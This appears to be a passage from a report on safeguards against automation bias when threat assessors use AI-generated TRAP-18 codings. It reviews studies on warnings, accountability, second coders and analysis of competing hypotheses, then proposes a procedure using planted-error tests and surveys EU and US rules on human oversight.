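The simplest safeguard is to tell people that AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which people did a simulated medical task with a biased AI, and a warning made them less likely to take on its bias. The warning worked about equally well whether the AI's errors were false alarms or misses. However, the participants had no medical training and may not have thought one kind of error worse than the other, whereas threat assessors presumably would. The 2026 trial in which warning cues raised physicians' scores is more relevant, because the participants were professionals working with a current kind of tool.

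*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on automated aids, found automation bias in experts and in teams, and concludes that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results conflict with that conclusion less than they seem to, because a warning can reduce a bias without preventing it. The Pakistani doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

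Experiencing an automated aid's failures may teach people more than being warned about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to supervise a simulated life support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later watched for faults more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones as often as the others did.

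People apparently learned to distrust only the function that had failed. In a related experiment on the same kind of task, exposing people to rare failures during training made them check the aid's recommendations more but didn't remove the problem. An assessor who has practised on files where the machine overlooked a passage might therefore learn to search for missing evidence but still accept the machine's misreading of evidence it found, so she would need practice with both kinds of error.

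*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two further experiments. The aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, which supports this kind of training. But of the people who followed wrong advice, some never looked at the contradictory information, some looked and discounted it, and some looked without taking it in. Training that only gets assessors to look at that information won't help the last two groups.

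Most of the effort in such training goes into preparing the files. Somebody has to plant believable errors and get experts to agree on the right codes, and the two experts on Mr Z's file didn't always agree.

### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it first. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants in a simple flight simulation that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

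Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which tested accountability on two groups of people, also reported its results in terms of how accountable people felt, and an employer can't easily impose that feeling.

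The pilots also tended to "remember" signals that they would have expected to see but that never appeared. An assessor who has to justify a code a week later might sincerely cite a passage that isn't in the file, so she should note the page when she codes the item.

Holding experts accountable for results would mean very little in threat assessment because attacks are so rare. A unit could instead hold them accountable for their process: which documents they read, what evidence counted against their codes and why they accepted the AI's. This is a sensible extension of the research, but Skitka and colleagues held people accountable for performance and accuracy, so their result doesn't directly support it. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that little accountability research concerns automation. Process accountability would add paperwork, which should cover accepted codes as well as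 rejected ones.

### Considering the opposite

People tend to judge evidence more leniently when it supports what they already believe. In "considering the opposite", they imagine how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. An assessor who dismisses Mr Z's statement that he did not intend to harm anyone would ask herself whether she would also have dismissed a statement that he did.

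Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, summarise the evidence for this strategy. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord and colleagues, it made students with firm opinions on the death penalty less inclined to discount evidence that conflicted with their views. Telling students to be fair and unbiased did not work. Specific questions seem to work better than general appeals, perhaps because most people think they are being fair already. Other research found that probability judgements were more accurate when the question stated both possibilities, such as whether a man will attack or not attack.

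Dhami and colleagues also describe an interactive video game that measured players' confirmation bias, explained it and gave them personal feedback. One session reduced the bias for at least two months. The question takes a few minutes per case, and a game takes about an hour. But no published study has tested either method on people coding a threat assessment file, and people who spot the bias in an exercise may still miss it in a case they care about.

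### Revealing the file in a planned order

Sequential unmasking comes from forensic science, where irrelevant information about a case can affect how an expert sees a fingerprint. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier. They told each expert that the prints were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their conclusion.

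Under linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records what she sees before she looks at the suspect's print. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to decisions that don't involve comparing two things. They propose ordering information by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is. An assessor of Mr Z might read his emails first, then his account of himself, and then the FBI agents' opinion that he was harmless. She would record her codes at each stage so everyone could see what the agents' opinion changed.

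The evidence for the problem is much stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking fixes it. Few experiments have compared experts who used sequential unmasking with experts who didn't, so the case for it rests mainly on the reasonable idea that people can't be biased by what they haven't read. Planning the order in which experts read the material also doesn't remove order effects. If Mr Z's most violent email always comes first, it may become the anchor instead. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that reports a meta-analysis, found no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere.

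Threat assessment also has a difficulty that fingerprint work lacks, because the context is often part of the evidence. A large purchase of fertiliser is normal for a farm, for example, but can be suspicious when the buyer lives in a city flat. An assessor who codes the case before seeing enough of its context may have to revise almost everything. A colleague must also sort the file, which takes time and exposes that colleague to everything in it.

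### A second coder who works alone

A second coder helps because she makes different mistakes. Suppose two coders each get 80 of 100 items right, with independent errors. They will disagree on 32 items, including 16 of the 20 that the first coder got wrong. If they settle these disagreements by going back to the file, they can correct most of the errors without rereading everything.

For ratings, the gain follows from the split of error into bias and noise. If *n* people rate a case independently and share the same bias, the expected squared error of their average is:

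bias² + noise² / *n*

With a bias of 1 and noise of 2, one rater has a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, two have 1 + 2 = 3, and four have 1 + 1 = 2. Adding more raters cannot bring the error below 1. If both coders have seen the same machine coding, or the referral that calls the man a nuisance, adding the second coder does not reduce the bias they share.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) provide the best figure from a related profession. They asked 50 British intelligence analysts for the probabilities of four explanations. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but often didn't. Adjusting each analyst's figures to obey the rules of probability, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. That figure covers both steps, so the improvement can't all be attributed to averaging. In the German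 study of psychiatric coding, which is closer to TRAP-18 work, the clinicians' most common code was right more often than the average clinician was.

A second coder doubles the expert hours, so many teams won't use one for every case. The second coder also has to code the case before hearing the first coder's view, because someone who only reviews the finished coding may anchor on it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

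Intelligence agencies have promoted analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more than any other safeguard. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation. After American agencies failed to foresee the September 11 attacks and misjudged Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law made structured techniques of this kind compulsory in intelligence work.

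The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that fits them all equally well. Then she adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Drawing the table can be useful. Mr Z's threatening emails fit a man preparing an attack, but they also fit a man venting his anger, so they do little to separate the two. An assessor who fills in the table may notice that. The scoring rule is much harder to defend, as an example from Mandel and colleagues shows:

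| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score | −2 | −1 |

Under the rule, B wins even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. In threat assessment, the rule would not count a weapons purchase and a floor plan as support for the explanation that a man is preparing an attack.

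Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on the same 50 analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and used it on the task, while the other half used whatever method they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man came from, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The right answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

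| | Used ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how much each fact could tell them | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. It also gives no guidance on base rates, which the analysts needed to get this task right. Judged on the 12 facts alone, the man was slightly more likely to be an Acanda than a Conda. But the Acanda made up only 5% of the population, so the probability that he was one was 8%. An assessor makes the same mistake by asking only whether a pupil's file looks like a school shooter's, without considering how rare school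 shooters are.

This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the scoring rule, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it. The rule may be flawed, so the others may have been right not to follow it. The groups were also so small that the trial could reliably have detected only a very large improvement, from 33% correct to about 72%. Mandel and colleagues analysed probability estimates from the same analysts and found that the group without ACH was slightly more accurate.

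Dhami and colleagues also found less confirmation bias than the rationale for ACH implies. Of the 20 analysts in the group without ACH whose method was clear, only four counted supporting evidence alone. ACH can't do much to reduce a bias that analysts don't have. However, the task was a simple puzzle about tribes, and the analysts had no stake in the answer. An analyst who has spent months warning about a suspect might show more confirmation bias.

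Other tests of ACH had similar results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), an early study of 24 people, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience as analysts, who had shown more of it to begin with. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real casework, and found that ACH did not make their probability judgements more coherent. The version of ACH the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff had no significant effect on confirmation bias in an experiment based on the Iraq weapons case, although that experiment had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect.

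In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either ACH or general information about biases, then gave them a case with one main suspect. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and ACH made no difference. Only about a third of the students taught ACH said they had used its table. Every student was taught something about bias, so the experiment can't show whether either lesson was better than none.

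Intelligence analysts do work similar to that of threat assessors, so these results should count for more than a study of meals. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) takes training and a lot of time per case, and a team would probably gain more by spending that time on a second coder.

### Counter-arguments and evidence without a verdict

Language models make two newer safeguards practical. In one, the model generates arguments against a code that it or the assessor has assigned. In the other, the model finds the relevant passages and the assessor does the coding.

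A 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues tested whether people rely less on a language model's mistakes when it explains both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Eighty people checked factual claims. Those given a single explanation worked faster than those using a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Explaining both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than those who had simply used a search engine.

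A language model can produce a fluent argument for either side of almost any question, so a counter-argument from one is weak evidence that the assessor's code is wrong. If both arguments sound good, she may fall back on what she already believed. A counter-argument is more useful when it quotes a fact she had missed.

Buçinca and several colleagues tested a variation in 2025 with 628 people. Their AI compared its choice with the one a person would probably have made and explained the difference. People who saw these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate while using the AI. A threat assessment tool could do the same for item 7 by explaining why four marriages don't rule out a failure to form lasting bonds. That might help an assessor keep her skill, but it would also teach her the AI's mistakes.

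A stricter safeguard is to withhold the AI's recommendation. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* contrasts automation that only presents relevant data with aids that recommend a decision, which can mislead users in situations the designers didn't foresee. In a 2022 study by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, people making nutritional choices learned nothing when an AI gave them a recommendation with an explanation, even if they had answered first. When they got only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion, they made better choices and learned.

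Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 on a display that gave the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Compared with an ordinary recommendation, it raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance. This approach suits structured professional judgement because the assessor still does the coding. It also saves some of the time that AI can save, because a machine can find passages in a two-thousand-page file faster than a person can.

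Evidence-only displays can mislead by leaving things out, just as summaries can. The assessor then has no wrong code to question and may assume that the search was complete. These displays therefore protect better against errors of commission than against errors of omission. The participants in studies of these displays were also mostly laypeople doing short tasks, and the evidence was prepared in advance. Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model can pick out the right passages for all 18 TRAP-18 items.

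### The safeguards compared

The ratings in this table are a judgement based on studies in other fields.

| Safeguard | Bias addressed | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding before seeing the machine's code | Over-reliance, anchoring | Moderate for the first judgement, weak for the final one | High: the full coding time |
| Forced pause | Over-reliance | Moderate, from laypeople | Low, but people may reject more good advice |
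| Written justifications | Over-reliance | Poor: they can raise acceptance of wrong codes | Low, plus time to check them |
| Confidence display | Over-reliance | Weak: no clear benefit | Low |
| Warnings | Over-reliance | Moderate, including one trial with physicians | Very low |
| Practice with machine failures | Over-reliance | Mixed, from small experiments | Medium: someone must prepare the files |
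| Accountability | Over-reliance | Mixed: no clear effect on pilots | Low to medium |
| Considering the opposite | Confirmation bias | Moderate, mainly from students | Very low |
| Sequential unmasking | Confirmation bias, anchoring | Good for the problem, thin for the remedy | Medium: someone else must sort the file |
| Independent second coder | Individual errors of either kind, but not shared bias | Fairly good, including from analysts and clinicians | High: twice the expert time |
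| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Confirmation bias | Poor: mostly null results, some adverse | Medium to high |
| Machine counter-arguments | Over-reliance, confirmation bias | Early and mixed | Low |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Over-reliance, anchoring | Early but promising | Medium: the assessor still does the coding |

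## How can a team use machine codings and keep its own judgement?

A team that uses machine codings has to combine a few safeguards into a routine that people will still follow when they are busy. Acklin and colleagues proposed such a routine for the TRAP-18. It protects the expert's first reading of the file, but it doesn't save her time or include a rule for resolving differences between her codings and the machine's. A fuller procedure can address those differences, though nobody seems to have tested either version on threat assessors.

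### The five steps and where they stop

The procedure proposed by Acklin and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The expert reviews the case material and codes every item alone, following the manual.
2. She gives the machine the guide to the instrument, the anonymised case and explicit instructions.
3. She compares the two codings and calculates how far they agree.
4. She runs the machine several more times to see whether its codes stay the same.
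5. She evaluates the machine's performance and integrates it into the final assessment and its justification.

They suggest the same steps for other instruments with items to code, including the HCR-20V3. Putting the expert's own coding first is sensible.

The word "integrates" leaves open how the expert should resolve a disagreement with the machine. If she coded pathway behaviour as absent and the machine coded it as present in three runs out of five, the procedure would allow her to reread the file, follow the majority, ask a colleague or keep her own code. The question didn't arise in the TRAP-18 study, which reported how far the coders agreed and didn't need a final assessment of Mr Z. Acklin and colleagues want the threat assessment team to act as gatekeeper until several studies have shown that AI is reliable and valid for this work. That role gives the team the final decision but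 no method for resolving disagreements.

Experts can therefore start deferring to the machine again at the last step, as some people did in the Spanish experiment on criminal cases. Steps 3 and 4 might even encourage this. A high κ gives the expert a reason to trust the machine on the few items where they differ. Stable codes also look trustworthy, but ChatGPT-4o's most stable disagreements with the experts included a plain error.

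The procedure's other shortcoming is the time it takes. An expert who follows the five steps still spends about three hours coding a file like Mr Z's and then has to compare the codings. The procedure saves time only compared with using two human coders. A team that can't afford a second coder gets a cheap second reading, which is worth having, but doesn't save time.

One compromise is for the expert to code the eight warning behaviours without the machine and let it propose codes for the ten distal characteristics. If every item takes equally long, that would save 10/18 of three hours, or 100 minutes. She would probably see more wrong codes on those ten items, and although they matter less than errors on warning behaviours, they could still affect her overall judgement. No experiment supports this compromise, so a team that tried it would have to check whether it made their assessments worse.

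### A fuller procedure, on an invented case

Mr K, a fictional 44-year-old, lost his job at a regional water company last year. He has since sent its managers 43 letters, and the head of security refers him to a threat assessment team. His file has 140 pages of letters, personnel records, notes from a conversation with his sister and entries from the security desk.

The assessor reads the file, codes all 18 items and notes the pages behind each code. She then locks the form, so she can add to it but can't change what she has entered. She has found no proximal warning behaviour, so she would monitor the case under the manual's rule of thumb.

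A colleague who hasn't seen her codes anonymises the file and runs the machine five times on a secure system. Its instructions are to quote a passage, with the page number, for every item it codes as present, along with the best passage against that code, and to answer "unknown" where the file doesn't settle an item. Ordinary search software then checks that each quotation occurs in the file, so nobody has to look for invented ones by hand.

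In *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis*, Abreu Filho (2026) proposes something similar for forensic psychiatry, a "claim–evidence map" that links each claim to its support. He scores the support from 0 to 1 based on where it comes from, whether anything corroborates it, how the model handled contradictions and how much of the material the model covered. His demonstrations are illustrative, so nobody knows whether the score improves decisions. But a team can ask the same questions about a quotation without calculating a score.

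On 14 items the codes agree. These are the other four:

| Item | Assessor's locked code | Machine, five runs | What the machine quoted | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Absent | Present in four | Page 97: he photographed the staff entrance on two mornings | Present |
| Leakage | Absent | Present in five | Page 58: "You will all pay for this" | Absent |
| Fixation | Absent | Present in five | Page 12: 43 letters in eleven months | Present, after a second person coded it |
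| History of criminal violence | Unknown | Absent in five | Nothing | Unknown |

The assessor had missed page 97, which is among thirty pages of delivery times. She reads it, agrees that photographing the entrance could be preparation, and changes her code with a written reason: "Overlooked the security log. Two visits, no errand recorded." The team now has a proximal warning behaviour and moves Mr K from monitoring to active management. This is the best case for machine coding, and it depends on the assessor reading the page herself.

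For leakage, by contrast, she keeps her code of "absent", even though the machine codings all agreed on a different one, because the next sentence of the letter gives the sum that Mr K's solicitor will claim at an employment tribunal. She writes a line explaining this decision too. If she had to give reasons only for changing a code, keeping her own would be easier, and a rule meant to stop her from deferring to the machine would encourage her to be stubborn.

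Rereading the file won't settle whether Mr K shows fixation. He writes about the company constantly, but he has found a new job and still sees his friends, and the experts have differed over whether fixation requires decline. The team therefore gives the item to a second person who hasn't heard the case discussed. She gets the definition, the file and the page references from both sides, without being told which side each came from. She codes the item as present before anyone tells her the other answers. If she had been unable to decide either, the team would have recorded the item as disputed and acted as though it were present, because a needless enquiry usually does less harm than a missed warning. The risk owner should agree to that default beforehand, since it is a judgement about harms rather than evidence.

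Nobody has asked the police for Mr K's record, so the machine's coding of "absent" for criminal violence means only that the file doesn't mention any. The assessor keeps the coding as "unknown" and requests the record.

The 14 agreed codes may include errors that the assessor and the machine share. To get an idea of how many, the second person also codes one randomly chosen agreed item in each case. The assessor then writes the overall judgement without asking the machine for one. If the four disputed items take her ten minutes each, the second person needs twenty minutes and the runs take fifteen, the procedure adds 75 minutes to the ordinary work, plus the time to anonymise the file.

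Some of this rests on experiments in other fields and some only on argument:

| Part of the procedure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Coding before seeing the machine's codes | Experiments, which show better first judgements but little lasting gain in final ones |
| Locking the first codes | Reasoning: nobody can count changes without a fixed starting point |
| Quoted passages with page numbers | Indirect and mixed evidence: sources can expose a wrong answer or make it more persuasive |
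| Written reasons for changing or keeping a code | Mixed evidence on accountability; the symmetry is reasoning |
| A second person who codes independently | Fairly good evidence for independent judgements; limiting her to a few items is reasoning |
| Spot checks of agreed codes | Reasoning |
| Acting on disputed warning behaviours | A value judgement |

### Measuring over-reliance with planted errors

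A team can't tell from Mr K's case whether its assessors defer too much to the machine. To find out, it can take closed or invented files, agree on reference codes, and replace some of the machine's codes with wrong ones before the assessors see them. The machine's discarded runs are a good source of believable errors. For example, the run that missed Mr Z's fixation includes a justification the machine wrote. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not which files are tests. Nobody should plant an error in a live case, where a false "absent" might influence a decision before anyone corrects it.

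Suppose an assessor codes 12 test files, or 216 items. The machine is wrong on 24 planted items and right on the rest.

| | Machine right (192 items) | Machine wrong (24 items) |
|---|---|---|
| First code right, and kept | 153 | 15 |
| First code right, changed to wrong | 0 | 5 |
| First code wrong, changed to right | 26 | 0 |
| First code wrong, and still wrong | 13 | 4 |

Two rates follow:

over-reliance = right codes given up ÷ right first codes that the machine contradicted = 5 / 20 = 25%

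under-reliance = wrong codes kept ÷ wrong first codes that the machine could have corrected = 13 / 39 = 33%

The team needs both. An assessor who ignored the machine completely would score 0% on over-reliance and 100% on under-reliance.

Her accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, but that measure counts all errors equally. Suppose three of the five correct codes she gave up were warning behaviours, all 26 corrections were distal characteristics, and the team thinks missing a warning behaviour is ten times as bad as another error. Her losses would then outweigh her gains, 32 to 26. The weight of ten is invented for this example, and a team would have to debate its own.

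Twenty chances to over-rely are also too few to judge one person. If an assessor gives up 5 correct codes out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. If eight assessors took the test and gave up 40 correct codes out of 160, the range would narrow to about 19% to 32%, or slightly wider because they all coded the same files. The results are therefore better for judging the procedure than for ranking staff. People may also be more careful when they suspect a test, so the figures probably understate the team's over-reliance.

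The locked forms are useful even in live cases, which have no reference codes. The second person can code a sample of the items on which assessors changed their codes, without knowing which code came first. If she agrees with the first code more often than with the changed one, assessors are probably giving up good codings because of the machine. The team should also have assessors code an occasional file without the machine, since a loss of skill would otherwise go unnoticed.

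Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, recommends that organisations test a tool on historical or mock files before using it on live reports, and decide in advance how many failures they will accept. He also recommends logging the model's version, the prompt template, the sources, and what the reviewer accepted or rejected, with an audit every quarter. Most of his advice is about finding the tool's errors, and planting errors would also test whether reviewers catch them.

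### Which tasks to hand over

Alexandre Hudon, a Montreal psychiatrist who writes about expert reports for courts, would give AI only tasks that are bounded, reversible and independently verifiable, such as indexing documents, transcribing interviews and building a chronology. He calls this AI "around the report". He would leave judgements of credibility, conclusions about risk and the final opinion to the expert, who must be able to defend them under cross-examination.

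How easily an assessor can verify a machine's TRAP-18 coding depends on whether it marks a warning behaviour as present or absent. If the machine codes leakage as present and quotes a post, the assessor can check the quotation in a minute. If it codes leakage as absent, she has to read the whole file to check. A team therefore has good reason to use a machine to look for warning behaviours, but not to let it rule them out.

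The same difficulty affects Hudon's list of permitted tasks, which includes summaries. He calls omission arguably the most dangerous error in forensic work, because a summary can leave out a contrary fact and still read well. In one study he reviews, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented something in 2 of 100 clinical summaries but omitted something relevant in 25. In another, GPT-4 Turbo made 1.75 omissions per hospital discharge narrative, twice as many as physicians did, though it invented slightly less. Hudon wants a reviewer to check every material statement against the records, but this finds only inventions, since an omitted fact leaves no statement to check. A summary therefore passes his test only if the expert reads the file anyway. It isn't fully reversible either, because deleting a summary doesn't make the expert forget it.

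Acklin and colleagues imagine a much larger role for AI once it has proved to be a reliable coder. An app would add up the items, justify them, and produce a determination of risk with proposals for managing the case. This is hard to reconcile with structured professional judgement, or with their own statement that the professional is obliged to weigh and integrate the risk factors.

A better argument for wide delegation is that human assessors also make mistakes. They miss pages and favour their own theories, and Hudon accepts that the fair comparison is between two imperfect systems. If a machine made clearly fewer errors than assessors on some item, insisting on the human code would leave people less safe, even if the assessor could explain that code in court. But nobody has shown that a machine does this on real threat assessment files, so Hudon's caution is right for now. It should be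 relaxed for particular items if good evidence arrives.

How accurate a machine needs to be also depends on what the team will do with its output. Abreu Filho evaluates models by net benefit, a standard measure in medicine that counts false alarms against correct ones according to the harm each does:

net benefit = true alarms / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of people assessed and *t* is the lowest probability of violence at which the team would act. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a method flagged seven of the ten future attackers and 360 others. If the action is intrusive surveillance, the team might act only when the chance of violence is at least 10%, so *t* is 0.1 and each false alarm counts against the method one-ninth as much as each correct flag counts for it. The net benefit is 0.007 − 0.040 = −0.033, which is worse than flagging nobody.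 If the action is a friendly conversation and the team would act on a 1% chance, the net benefit is 0.007 − 0.0036 = 0.0034, so the method helps a little.

An AI assessment alone should not be grounds for reasonable suspicion, because a machine's code adds no fact to the file. The photographs on page 97 might justify suspicion of Mr K, and they would do so equally whether the machine or the assessor found them. The campaign group Privacy International reached the same conclusion at a side event of the UN Human Rights Council in 2026, but its reason was that AI predictions are only probabilities. That reason is weaker, because human predictions are uncertain too and suspicion is itself a matter of probability.

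### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act lists several police uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing the risk that a person will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. A system that codes TRAP-18 items for the police would very probably count as high-risk. A police unit that sets up a general chatbot for this purpose may take on the legal duties of a provider, which are heavier than a user's. The Act bans predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

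Many threat assessments fall outside these rules. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. It also doesn't clearly cover a school team working without the police, because its education category is about matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. Organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the police uses above.

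The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate for the police. It doesn't require this for assessments of whether a person will commit violence, though a second person would be at least as useful there.

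In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert testimony had a person given it, it would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, including sufficient facts and a reliable method. The federal rulemakers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force and can't take effect before December 2027 because of the approvals it needs. An assessor who testifies about her own coding already comes under Rule 702, the rule for experts, so the new rule would matter mainly if somebody submitted a machine coding without an assessor who could be questioned about it.

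According to Hudon, Canada's Federal Court expects experts to disclose any use of AI where their reports summarize their methods, and holds the person who signs a report responsible for its accuracy. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, classes an opinion generated by AI as an extreme risk. The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance leaves responsibility for decisions with the psychologist. It addresses psychologists who provide health services, so a detective or security officer on the same team may have no equivalent guidance.

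International guidance specific to extremism is broader and less binding. The United Nations' *PVE Day* page announced the 12 February 2026 launch of a practice guide on AI in preventing violent extremism, with a template for assessing risks and a checklist on human rights and ethics. Small Wars Journal's *AI and PCVE* (2026) summarises the guide's safeguards as documented risk assessment before deployment, continuous human oversight and audits. It also reports that fewer than a quarter of the 120 practitioners in the guide's 45-country survey used AI. The uses it describes, such as monitoring open sources and spotting synthetic media, differ considerably from coding one person's file.

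The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe considers the effectiveness of generative AI in this field largely unproven. Its brief, *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), recommends small pilots and internal policies, which suits a team starting out with test files. But the brief leaves out AI tools that police and security agencies use against terrorism, so it doesn't address much of the work discussed here.

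### Can people do the overseeing?

Nearly all these rules rely on a competent person who will notice when the machine is wrong. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that person often doesn't exist. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (final version 2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and the person overseeing it can take the blame when it fails.

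The evidence on doctors and puzzle-solvers considerably supports him. But child-welfare staff did catch many wrong scores when they could look up the facts, so people's ability to oversee a machine can change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The Spanish officers who can't lower a VioGén score lack some of that power, and the Basque judge who receives only a number lacks the information. An assessor with the file, the definitions and the right to disagree has both, though she may have less self-control at the end of a long shift.

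Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He distinguishes oversight in which a person helps make the decision from oversight in which she only corrects a decision the machine has made. Green's objection is strongest against the corrective kind, where doing nothing means accepting the output. Coding first gives the assessor a part in making the decision, since there is no assessment until she has coded the case. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because she can still give up her codes for the machine's afterwards.

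Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human and trust the algorithm. A planted-error test could supply some of the evidence that oversight works, and a unit that refuses to run one has little basis for telling the public that its experts will catch the machine's mistakes. Public approval is harder to win, because a unit can't publish its case files and may not want potential attackers to know what its software looks for. It could still publish its procedure, the number of planted errors its assessors accepted, and the error rate at which it would stop using the machine.
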